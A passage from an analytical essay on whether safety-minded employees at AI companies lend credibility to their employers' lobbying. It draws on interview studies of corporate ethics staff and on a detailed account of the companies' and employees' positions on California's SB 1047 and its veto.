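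She may also be right. People learn things inside companies that outsiders don't know, and it would be strange if none of it changed their minds. She could check this by listing the views she has changed since joining. If she has been learning from evidence, some of the changes should be awkward for the company. If all of them are convenient for the company, she should suspect that she has absorbed her colleagues' opinions.

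This kind of drift is hard for the employee to notice. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues warn in the introduction to *When There's no Fun in Funding* that scholars who advise companies and governments on technology ethics may be unable to tell that the engagement is superficial or manipulative. Officials may not notice the drift either. In the legislator example, an employee who has drifted could go from making false claims 30% of the time to 80% of the time, while her reputation still rests on what she wrote before she joined. Because she believes what she says, she will probably sound more convincing than someone following instructions.

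Other employees keep their views but stop expressing them. Hermle suggests that policy staff practise "anticipatory obedience", avoiding conflict with management to protect their pay, shares, reputation and future influence. Future influence may especially tempt someone who took the job to reduce risk. She might stay silent about a bad amendment this year so that management will listen to her when a much more dangerous model is ready. That could be wise, but she could repeat the same reasoning every year and never object to anything.

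Her silence can also mislead officials. A legislator who knows her views may expect her to speak up about a dangerous amendment, and take it as a good sign when she doesn't.

### Who is left to argue the other side

When a company hires an expert from an advocacy group, the group loses her expertise to the company. This can weaken the case for regulation even if she never meets an official, or is completely honest with those she does meet.

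Cover does more damage when few independent people know enough to contradict the company. Suppose the legislator in the example has heard the trusted employee say that the provision is unworkable, and thinks there is a 75% chance that this is true. An independent expert would dispute the claim 80% of the time if it were false and 20% if it were true. If he asks her and she disputes it, his estimate falls to 43%. If she left last month to join the company and nobody has replaced her, it stays at 75%.

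Hermle thinks a job on a leading company's policy or governance team is a dream for many ambitious people who worry about AI, and that they might do more good in government, research or advocacy. He doesn't extend the argument to technical safety researchers, because he believes companies also want their systems to be safe and that companies' interests diverge from the public's mainly over outside constraints. Greenblatt worries in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that people neglect work at independent policy organisations partly because it seems lower-status. He lists groups where they could apply, including Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both writers offer opinions about careers, and neither measures how many people the companies have drawn away.

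The loss may be smaller than it looks, since the advocacy group can hire someone else. Staff can also return to public service with better knowledge, as Jade Leung did after OpenAI. But if people with these skills are as scarce as defenders of company jobs say, the advocacy group will struggle to replace the person who left.

### Would it make any difference if she weren't there?

The company would probably lobby against the provision whoever worked there, as her defenders can argue. But if an ordinary lobbyist replaced her, the legislator's confidence in the argument would be 0.53 instead of 0.75.

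Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) note that people also defend selling weapons to dictatorships, overprescribing opioids and selling toxic financial products by arguing that "someone else will." An argument that so many people find convenient is worth checking against the facts of each case.

A better reply is that officials may discount everyone from the company alike. If the legislator assumes that the employee would make a false claim as often as a lobbyist, 80% of the time, her reputation gives the company no cover. There is some evidence that officials do not simply follow companies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on possible US rules for AI. It found that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, and it found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to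 overwhelm regulators with technical information.

Tran and colleagues also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they then reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. However, other research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Written comments are also usually made on behalf of an organisation, whereas the trust at issue here is placed in a person and probably matters most in meetings that leave no public record.

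The discount also has to be nearly complete to remove the problem. If the legislator thinks the employee would make a false claim 50% of the time, he gives her claim a 64% chance of being true. Because she follows instructions, he should give it only a 53% chance, so about half of the original cover remains.

If officials discount everything that company staff tell them, they also discount an honest employee's accurate warnings. Her defenders therefore can't claim both that officials ignore her reputation and that she does good by giving them information they trust.

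### Telling earned trust from cover

The legislator could record the employee's claims and see how many turn out to be true. In the example, an employee who has earned his trust would be right 75% of the time, and one who follows instructions would be right 53% of the time. The legislator would need nearly 40 claims to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards. Many claims could never be checked, because the legislature would drop the provision in question before anyone found out whether it worked.

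He will learn faster by watching what she does when her company makes a false claim. In the example, an honest employee declines to repeat a false claim 70% of the time, and an obedient one 20% of the time. One refusal therefore multiplies his starting odds that she is honest by 3.5, and two refusals multiply them by about 12. If she repeats a claim that proves false, the odds fall by a factor of about 2.7. He learns nothing from her true claims about which kind of employee she is, since both kinds make them equally often.

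Most refusals happen inside the company. If a safety-motivated staff member won't make an argument, management can send a lobbyist to make it, and the legislator sees only the lobbyist. He could ask the staff member whether she personally believes the provision is unworkable, and notice if she answers that this is the company's position. He could also compare what she says with what she published before joining and, if the two differ, ask what changed her mind.

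Companies could make this easier by showing how they reach their positions. Wagner's criteria for taking a company's ethical commitments seriously include independent outside oversight and openness about the reasons for its decisions. For a policy team, that might mean publishing the main arguments for and against a position and recording whether the people responsible for safety agreed with it.

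A policy team's power does not show that it advances safety. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central enough that closing it would disrupt the company's work. A policy team may well meet all three conditions because the company needs it for lobbying. They also describe a co-opted ethics office, which promotes good conduct in some decisions while using its power to help the company behave badly in others. A safety-motivated policy team could do the same.

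The most useful refusals to look for are those that harm the company's interests, such as when an employee declines to support its main objection to a bill shortly before a vote. Dissent on a minor clause is weaker evidence, because the company loses little by allowing it.

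## What do studies of ethics and responsibility staff inside companies find?

Officials rarely see an employee refuse to argue for her company's position, but researchers can ask her about it in confidence. The closest such evidence comes from interviews with technology company staff whose job is to make products fairer or less harmful. Like safety-motivated policy staff, they raise concerns that may cost the company money, and they usually need someone else's agreement before anything changes.

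### Whom the researchers interviewed

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", people responsible for ethics across several parts of a company. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked people who try to make machine learning systems fair and accountable how their organisations helped or hindered them. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed "ethics entrepreneurs", their name for staff who have to persuade colleagues because they lack the authority to order a change. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary software engineers who had ethical concerns about their work.

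| Study | Interviews | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, plus fieldwork | Mostly team leaders, at companies with over 1,000 employees and a large presence in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | People from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former responsible AI staff, at companies with about 6,000 employees or more |
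| Widder and colleagues | 21, plus 115 survey responses | Software engineers at firms of all sizes |

These studies are now dated. Widder and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the companies that Ali and colleagues studied were all far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic were at the time.

The participants may also be unrepresentative. Widder and colleagues deliberately recruited engineers who had ethical concerns, and they say their results can't show how common any concern is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The bias could run in either direction, since the people with the worst experiences may be among those who refused, but contented staff may also have seen little reason to talk.

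Few of the interviewees did anything like government affairs. Rakova and colleagues interviewed four people in policy roles, but they chose participants whose work directly affected machine learning products, which is different from preparing a company's case to legislators.

### What staff managed to change

Most coworkers were friendly to the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, and many said they wanted to help, but the staff still needed diplomacy to get products changed. One interviewee found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make something better. Staff had the most success when teams consulted them while still designing the product.

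Some staff also changed how their company was organised. Rakova and colleagues heard of several cases in which volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. In a few others, employees persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a priority across the company. More often, though, interviewees said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press.

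Whether engineers could get a concern addressed depended largely on how far it threatened the business. Widder and colleagues arrange their cases by the scope of the concern. In one of the narrowest, an engineer reported an apparent fault in software that simulated construction cranes, and the company immediately investigated and found a data entry error. A harder case involved a tool that rounded down the coordinates of properties and so could wrongly deny people insurance. The engineer suggested flagging borderline properties for another check, but the client refused, the engineer's manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. In one of the broadest cases, an engineer at a payday lender felt that he couldn't raise his concern at all, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

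If lobbying works the same way, a policy employee will find it much easier to correct a factual mistake in a letter to a legislator than to get her company to accept liability for catastrophes. She could then have many real successes without having any influence on the most important question.

Staff often won arguments by appealing to the company's interests. One engineer worried that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too small to build the identification system. Interviewees in the study by Rakova and colleagues asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Such arguments are weakest when a harmful decision is profitable and unlikely to be noticed, as when a company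 quietly weakens a clause in a bill.

### What stopped them

Ethics staff seldom had the power to delay a product. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model and set a launch date. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that no vice president wanted to speak up for a team that was getting in the way of somebody's launch. A director who worked outside ethics told them he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, though academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

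Companies also demanded proof that ethics staff could rarely supply. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) argues that the dominance of quantified methods in AI ethics can make concerns based on lived experience seem less legitimate. A policy employee who warns of a catastrophe that has never happened faces a similar problem, because the cost of complying with a bill is much easier to estimate.

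Frequent reorganisations broke up the friendships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Metcalf and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than procedure. They describe three beliefs that shape what people in the industry will consider: that talented insiders are the best judges of a problem, that most problems have a technical solution, and that the market limits what a company can do. Ethics owners who accept these beliefs tend to propose checklists and software tools, which fit easily into the existing business. Believing that insiders know best also makes it easy to dismiss legislators who get technical details wrong.

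At ethics events in Silicon Valley, Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation needed to stave off government regulation. One interviewee said that a lack of regulation made ethics work logistically easier. Others suspected that companies would do anything profitable that the law did not forbid, which is a reason to want more law. An employee can therefore care sincerely about preventing harm and still prefer to leave the decisions to people like herself, so knowing that she is safety-motivated doesn't tell us which rules she will support.

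### What they paid for trying

About 40% of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. A few described stress-related problems. Several interviewees left their organisations within about a year of the interviews, before the paper was submitted, though the paper doesn't establish why.

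An interviewee who had started the ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he had no protection and expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong. Many interviewees thought the risks were greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and often mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

Some of the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues suffered more. One was so distressed by what his employer wanted him to do that he vomited in the car park before work. Another raised a concern about a job-matching service in the aid sector, and a director replied that the sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was more or less over. Engineers found it easier to object if they had savings or supportive parents, and harder if they had dependants or an employer-sponsored visa. Some also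 found it harder to complain to a friendly boss, which may be a common difficulty at AI companies where policy staff like and respect the executives.

Resigning did not reliably stop the work, as the replaceability argument would suggest. One engineer turned down a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and concluded that it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. Another left a project and heard that the client had then cancelled it.

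Most engineers probably never object, so those in the interview studies who issued ultimatums or resigned are likely a minority. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a paper by researchers in Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on for their current employer, but according to IT Brew, most would ignore the problem when placed in a compromising position.

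### When a company creates a role and carries on as before

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations under outside pressure adopt formal policies and roles that make them look legitimate, while daily work changes little. They called this decoupling. Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school principal who introduces a plan to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to check whether anyone follows it.

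The sociologists Bromley and Powell later distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, people don't do what the policy requires. An AI company might announce that a safety specialist reviews its letters on every bill, then send them without showing them to her. In means-ends decoupling, people do the work, but it has little connection with the result. The specialist might read every letter and comment carefully, but management sends almost the same letter.

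Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a policy that does little to achieve its goal, to be more common where results are hard to measure and where people inside the organisation promote an outside cause. Both are true of AI policy work. This kind of decoupling also gives a company better cover than an unimplemented policy would, because its safety specialist can truthfully tell a legislator that she reviews everything.

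Ali and colleagues think decoupling describes AI ethics well, but they reject the view that the work is all a façade. Their interviewees got some products changed, but not consistently, because the outcome depended on who was on a product team and whether they cared. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. If the same is true of policy teams, a good outcome on one bill is weak evidence that the next will go well.

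Interviews can show how decoupling happens, but testing whether a role changes a company's conduct requires comparing the company with similar ones that lack the role, which none of these four studies does. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That share presumably includes auditors whose clients ignored only one recommendation, so it doesn't show how often clients ignore recommendations.

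Research on corporate compliance comes closer to testing the question. Rakova and colleagues cite a 1999 analysis by Weaver and colleagues of ethics practices at Fortune 1000 companies, which concluded that central principles are not enough and that ordinary managers must also build ethics into their work. Metcalf and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin of chief risk officers and risky financial derivatives when they warn that a safeguard can contribute to the outcome it was meant to prevent. A policy team could have this effect if executives, like the researchers who defer to it, assumed that its safety-minded members had already checked a lobbying position. But it is unclear how much of the result would carry over, because a chief risk officer is a senior executive who oversees a company's own risks, while a policy analyst advises on rules for a whole industry.

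### What experts say about AI companies' influence on policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about lobbying in early 2024. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13, and control of information in fewer. Wei and colleagues had shown each expert a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the counts measure how many experts recognised a channel and are weak evidence of how much it changes laws. Only two of the interviewees were current or former congressional staff.

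Safety-motivated staff probably matter most, for good or ill, in agenda-setting. Some experts worried that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy set the agenda for regulation, while 80,000 Hours welcomes that policy's spread to other companies. Both views can be right, because a company that writes a sensible safety policy gives legislators a useful model but also encourages them to start from what the industry already does. Wei and colleagues say that this kind of agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

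*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, also found that companies often try to frame the debate. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers looked for evidence in news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. Influence over narratives was among the most common types, along with violations and contentious interpretations of existing law. News articles and expert interviews have different weaknesses, so their agreement about framing is somewhat reassuring, though neither method can measure its effect on legislation.

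A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Technically skilled policy staff make such arguments possible, though they can also correct real mistakes in a bill. Other experts said that companies publicise responsible uses of AI but disclose little about how they built their models.

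Even an employee who changes her company's position may not change what the industry lobbies for. A congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and large companies may have considerable control over those associations. A company's policy team could endorse a bill while an association the company helps fund lobbies to defeat it.

One think tank leader believed that some companies genuinely support regulation, but that more self-interested actors can co-opt their positions, accidentally or on purpose. For example, if a safety-minded team persuades its company to support a strong national standard, lobbyists who want no rules at all could cite that support when they ask a state legislature to wait for Congress.

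## What did the companies and their staff do over California's SB 1047?

AI companies had to take a position on SB 1047, a specific and fairly strict safety bill, and several did so in public letters. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, the California legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Current and former staff also wrote to the governor, so we can compare what the companies asked for with what some of the people who worked there wanted.

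### What the bill required

The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have to test whether such a model could cause or enable critical harm, which meant roughly mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and write a safety and security protocol for preventing that harm. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, developers would also have to publish a redacted version of the protocol, undergo an outside audit every year and be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control.

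SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power. It would also have protected employees who warned the state about dangerous models.

Until it was amended in August, the bill would also have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, which Anthropic called pre-harm enforcement. It would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance that developers had to consider.

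AI company employees probably influenced the bill before their employers took public positions on it. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for better protection for people who warn about AI risks. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that an Assembly committee recommended wider whistleblower protections shortly afterwards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill by quoting the employees' letter. Vox had also just revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their equity, so the letter wasn't the committee's only reason to act.

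### Anthropic's conditions for supporting it

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was next to vote on the bill. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the letter. He wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but would support it if legislators made all the changes the company proposed, and "may or may not" if they made only some.

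Anthropic accepted the bill's aim. Dempsey wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that every leading developer should have something like an SSP, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic objected to how the original bill would supply that reason, which was to have the state set standards and sue companies that fell short. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own SSPs, with the state checking only that they published them, followed them and didn't lie about them. Under its proposal, a developer whose SSP had been poor would be more likely to have to pay after a catastrophe.

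Dempsey argued that a developer should share the blame for what other people do with its model. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not realistically have prevented this. But developers can in principle train an AI system to avoid taking part in an attack, so in his view they have a duty to look for such uses and take reasonable steps to stop them.

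The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation was one of the bill's sponsors, says in *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that Wiener proposed the amendments in response to several parties, including Anthropic. The table gives Anthropic's main requests and what happened to them.

| Provision | What Anthropic asked for in July | What legislators did in August |
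|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | Limit it to failures to write, publish or follow an SSP, false statements about one, and imminent catastrophic risks | Allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Count the quality of the SSP when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care | Agreed |
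| Criminal penalties | Remove them, along with terms such as "perjury" | Replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Remove them | Kept them |
| Whistleblower protections | Cover only direct employees who report false statements about an SSP or breaches of it | Did not address the request, according to Anthropic |
| Incident reports | Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours | Kept the short deadline |

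Brookings calls the change to pre-harm enforcement the most significant amendment and says that Anthropic requested it. In one respect, legislators went further than Anthropic had asked. Dempsey's letter would have kept pre-harm enforcement against a company that lied about its SSP. After the amendments, Pluribus News reported, companies would face civil penalties only if harm or a threat to public safety occurred. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a dishonest company to comply, but could not fine it until the lie had contributed to such harm or such a threat.

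### Which requests had a safety case?

Anthropic's best argument against enforcement before harm occurred was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes could believe this. Anthropic's own equivalent of an SSP, the responsible scaling policy, was less than a year old. Executives had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with less experience might require the wrong tests, and companies would then put money and scarce researchers into passing them.

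But liability has a serious weakness as a way to prevent catastrophes, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million and lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to society is

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million,

so the company should take it. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the precaution saves it at most

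0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

in expected damages, which is half of what the precaution costs. The company would have a financial reason to skip it. The incentive is weaker still if the company doubts that a court would trace the catastrophe to its model.

Liability also has the least effect on the companies that worry least, because a company that sees no chance of catastrophe expects to pay nothing. Dempsey presented the freedom of honest sceptics to ignore risks they didn't believe in, at their own peril, as a virtue of the proposal, but the public would share that peril. Pre-harm enforcement exists largely to deal with companies like this.

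I think Anthropic had a real safety argument for loosening the standards, but a much weaker one for waiting until harm was imminent before penalising a reckless company. The version in its letter, which would have let the state act against a company that ignored its safety and security protocol, was more defensible than the amendment legislators adopted.

Anthropic's request to link liability to the quality of a company's safety and security protocol (SSP) is harder to explain as self-interest, because the resulting law could make Anthropic pay for attacks carried out by its customers. Anthropic may have expected to have a better SSP than its rivals, so that the rule would hurt them more. It may have been motivated by both safety and competition, but a company that only wanted a lighter burden had no need to ask for this clause.

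Dempsey's proposal to abolish the Frontier Model Division followed from the argument about standards, since an agency that sets no standards has little to do. His worry that the division might harm start-ups is less convincing, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million. He also proposed letting the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for coverage but not lower it, which would have narrowed the law over time. If developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply, the agency could not have lowered the threshold to cover them.

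Some of the smaller requests plainly favoured safety. One was to remove wording that could have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it.

Anthropic said the customer checks should be dropped because they duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developer safety. Duplication does waste effort, but it is clearly useful for safety to know who is buying enough computing power to train a dangerous model. A state rule would also still help if the federal one was narrower or later disappeared. The checks would mostly have burdened cloud companies, including Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Critics can point to that as a motive, but it isn't evidence that Amazon asked for the change.

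Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, arguing from experience that the shorter deadline would distract the people handling the incident. A safety-minded official could accept that argument and still ask for a short notice within 72 hours and a full report later. Anthropic's request mainly reduced its own burden, and it would have left the state and other developers uninformed for up to 15 days while an attack or theft might still be under way.

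The whistleblower request looks worst when combined with the others. Each company would decide what went into its SSP, and the bill would protect only employees who reported lies about the SSP or breaches of it. An employee who believed that the SSP failed to address a serious danger would have no protection under the bill as long as the company followed the SSP. Existing law wouldn't help much, since it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, according to The Markup. Dempsey worried that broad protections would encourage spurious complaints and leaks of trade secrets. The bill already reduced the risk of leaks by protecting only disclosures to government officials. A company with many safety-motivated employees asked legislators to narrow protections that other safety-motivated employees had publicly requested a few weeks earlier.

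### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a letter, this time signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain.

Whether "halfway" is fair depends on how much weight each request gets. Legislators refused three of Anthropic's seven requests in the table, but those three were less important. They granted most of what Anthropic wanted on pre-harm enforcement, which it had treated as a central concern.

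Amodei still objected to ambiguities in the bill. He feared that the Government Operations Agency's power to set binding requirements for auditors might indirectly bring back prescriptive standards. He also thought the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred left room for overreach. But he called compliance feasible and expected the remaining problems to be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

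In the letter, Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. The dangers could therefore arrive before the rules. He partly anticipated this, arguing that the law should give companies strong incentives in the meantime and that Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

Anthropic never says in the letter that it supports the bill. The subject line gives only the bill's number and author, whereas the July letter was headed "support if amended". The omission was consistent with what Dempsey had promised, since legislators made only some of the changes. People read the second letter differently. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic declined to support or oppose the final bill, while *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account drawn from the bill's supporters, says that the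 company ultimately came out in support. The governor could have found a reason to sign the bill in the letter, but he could also have vetoed it without overruling Anthropic.

### OpenAI's opposition and two former employees' reply

OpenAI initially took no public position. The Nation (2024) reports that a company spokeswoman opposed the bill in the New York Times in mid-August. On 21 August, the same day as Amodei's letter, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter formally opposing the bill, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

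Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. He said that if states competed for the few people who understand AI, every agency would end up with less expertise. He also warned that differing state laws would slow innovation and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. As evidence of good faith, he listed federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing.

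Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI proposed no changes to the bill's text. It said it supported the intent behind some provisions, but it objected to a state regulating this subject at all, and no amendment could have met that objection. It argued that states could instead deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered the next day. Both had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. Saunders had been on its technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they told Newsom and legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying.

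Their replies to Kwon were mostly good. They pointed out that none of the federal measures he listed would protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. If Congress did pass a strong law later, it could override California's. OpenAI had already made voluntary commitments similar to the bill's requirements, and the bill would let the state enforce them. Because the bill covered anyone doing business in California, a company couldn't escape it by moving its offices.

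A company could still avoid the law by not releasing models in California. Kwon had quoted a member of Congress, Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies might do this. But such a company would give up customers in a very large market to avoid rules that Amodei had just called feasible. Saunders and Kokotajlo also recalled that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act and then stayed.

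They were less persuasive about OpenAI's motives. They wrote that its complaints "don't seem in good faith", citing its past security failures and its exit agreements. Those are reasons to distrust the company, but a company with that record could still sincerely prefer federal law. Their better reason for suspicion was that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but was now opposing an actual bill.

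According to *Disappointed but not surprised*, a republished TechCrunch report, an OpenAI representative said that the two had mischaracterised the company's position, and repeated that frontier AI safety should be regulated at the federal level. The response did not address their point that Congress was unlikely to act.

Saunders and Kokotajlo used Amodei's letter as evidence against OpenAI. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic requested, but they praised the company for raising specific concerns and then acknowledging that legislators had addressed many of them. Amodei's statement that compliance was feasible was valuable to the bill's supporters because his company would have had to comply.

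### More than a hundred staff support the bill

On 9 September, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement backing the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks.

Reports differ slightly on how many AI company employees signed in support of the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. After the veto, the bill's sponsors claimed more than 120 supporters at frontier AI companies, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Signatures added after publication may explain the difference.

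Only about a third of the 113 signatories contradicted a current employer. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that 37 worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest were former employees or worked for companies that had not opposed it, such as Anthropic, whose co-founder Chris Olah signed. Some signed anonymously, which suggests that they thought signing might be risky.

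None of the signatories named by Axios and Tech.co was a current member of a policy team. Those named include well-known researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Policy staff may still have agreed with the letter, because people whose job is to present the company's case have more to lose by contradicting it in public. But the dissent that officials could see came mainly from people outside the policy teams.

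The statement was also a partial answer to OpenAI. It addressed whether companies could test their models, but Kwon's main objection was about which level of government should make the rules. OpenAI did not publicly change its position in the 20 days before the veto.

### Google, Meta and the veto

*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* lists Google and Meta among the bill's opponents and xAI among its supporters. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that a Meta representative said in August that it was "really a hard bill" to fix by editing, and that Anthropic had offered to support an amended version.

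The full remark, that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", suggests Meta objected to the bill's whole approach more than to particular clauses.

The Nation reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Anthropic was therefore telling legislators that it might support an amended bill while a group it belonged to was telling them to reject the bill.

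Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), his main stated objection was that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

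Neither company had made that argument. Anthropic had welcomed the focus on large developers, and its proposal on thresholds would have let the state exempt more models. The bill's supporters doubt that Newsom's argument was sincere, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* blames the veto on wealthy investors with political ties to him, such as Ron Conway. The account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side and offers no direct evidence of what persuaded the governor.

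### Did the amendments gain votes or only weaken the bill?

The recorded votes don't show the wider support that Anthropic had predicted its changes would bring. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records that the Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, before the August amendments. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the Assembly passed the amended version 49–15. The Senate, the only chamber that voted both before and after the amendments, then approved it 29–9, with three fewer votes in favor and eight more against than in May.

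The bill might have done worse without the amendments, since OpenAI and several members of Congress came out against it during the summer. Abolishing the Frontier Model Division probably also reduced the bill's cost to the state, as Pluribus News noted, which would matter to an appropriations committee. But the amendments did not win over OpenAI, Google or Meta, and the clearest gain in support came from Anthropic itself.

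A weaker bill can still be the better choice if it is more likely to become law. Suppose the amended bill would have prevented 70% as much harm as the original. The amendments were then worth making only if they multiplied the chance of enactment by more than

1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43,

for example by raising it from 30% to more than 43%. Nobody knows what the original chance was. The veto shows that the amendments did not secure the governor's signature, but it doesn't show that they were a mistake when Wiener agreed to them.

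The request to give companies 15 days instead of three to report an incident would be much harder to defend in this way. The extra time seems very unlikely to have changed a legislator's or governor's mind about the whole bill.

### What the fight says about influence and cover

Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to comply with the bill. Anthropic negotiated and cautiously praised the result, while OpenAI opposed the bill outright. If safety-motivated staff caused this difference, their influence was impressive, but OpenAI employed such people too. At least 15 of its employees at the time backed the bill, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage still worked there, but their presence wasn't enough to change the company's position.

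The executives also differed. Amodei had warned the US Senate about catastrophic risks a year earlier, and he signed the August letter. When a chief executive already believes in the danger, the policy team may make little difference to whether the company takes the bill seriously. It may have more influence over details, such as the deadline for incident reports, and Anthropic's requests on several of those details were the hardest to justify on safety grounds.

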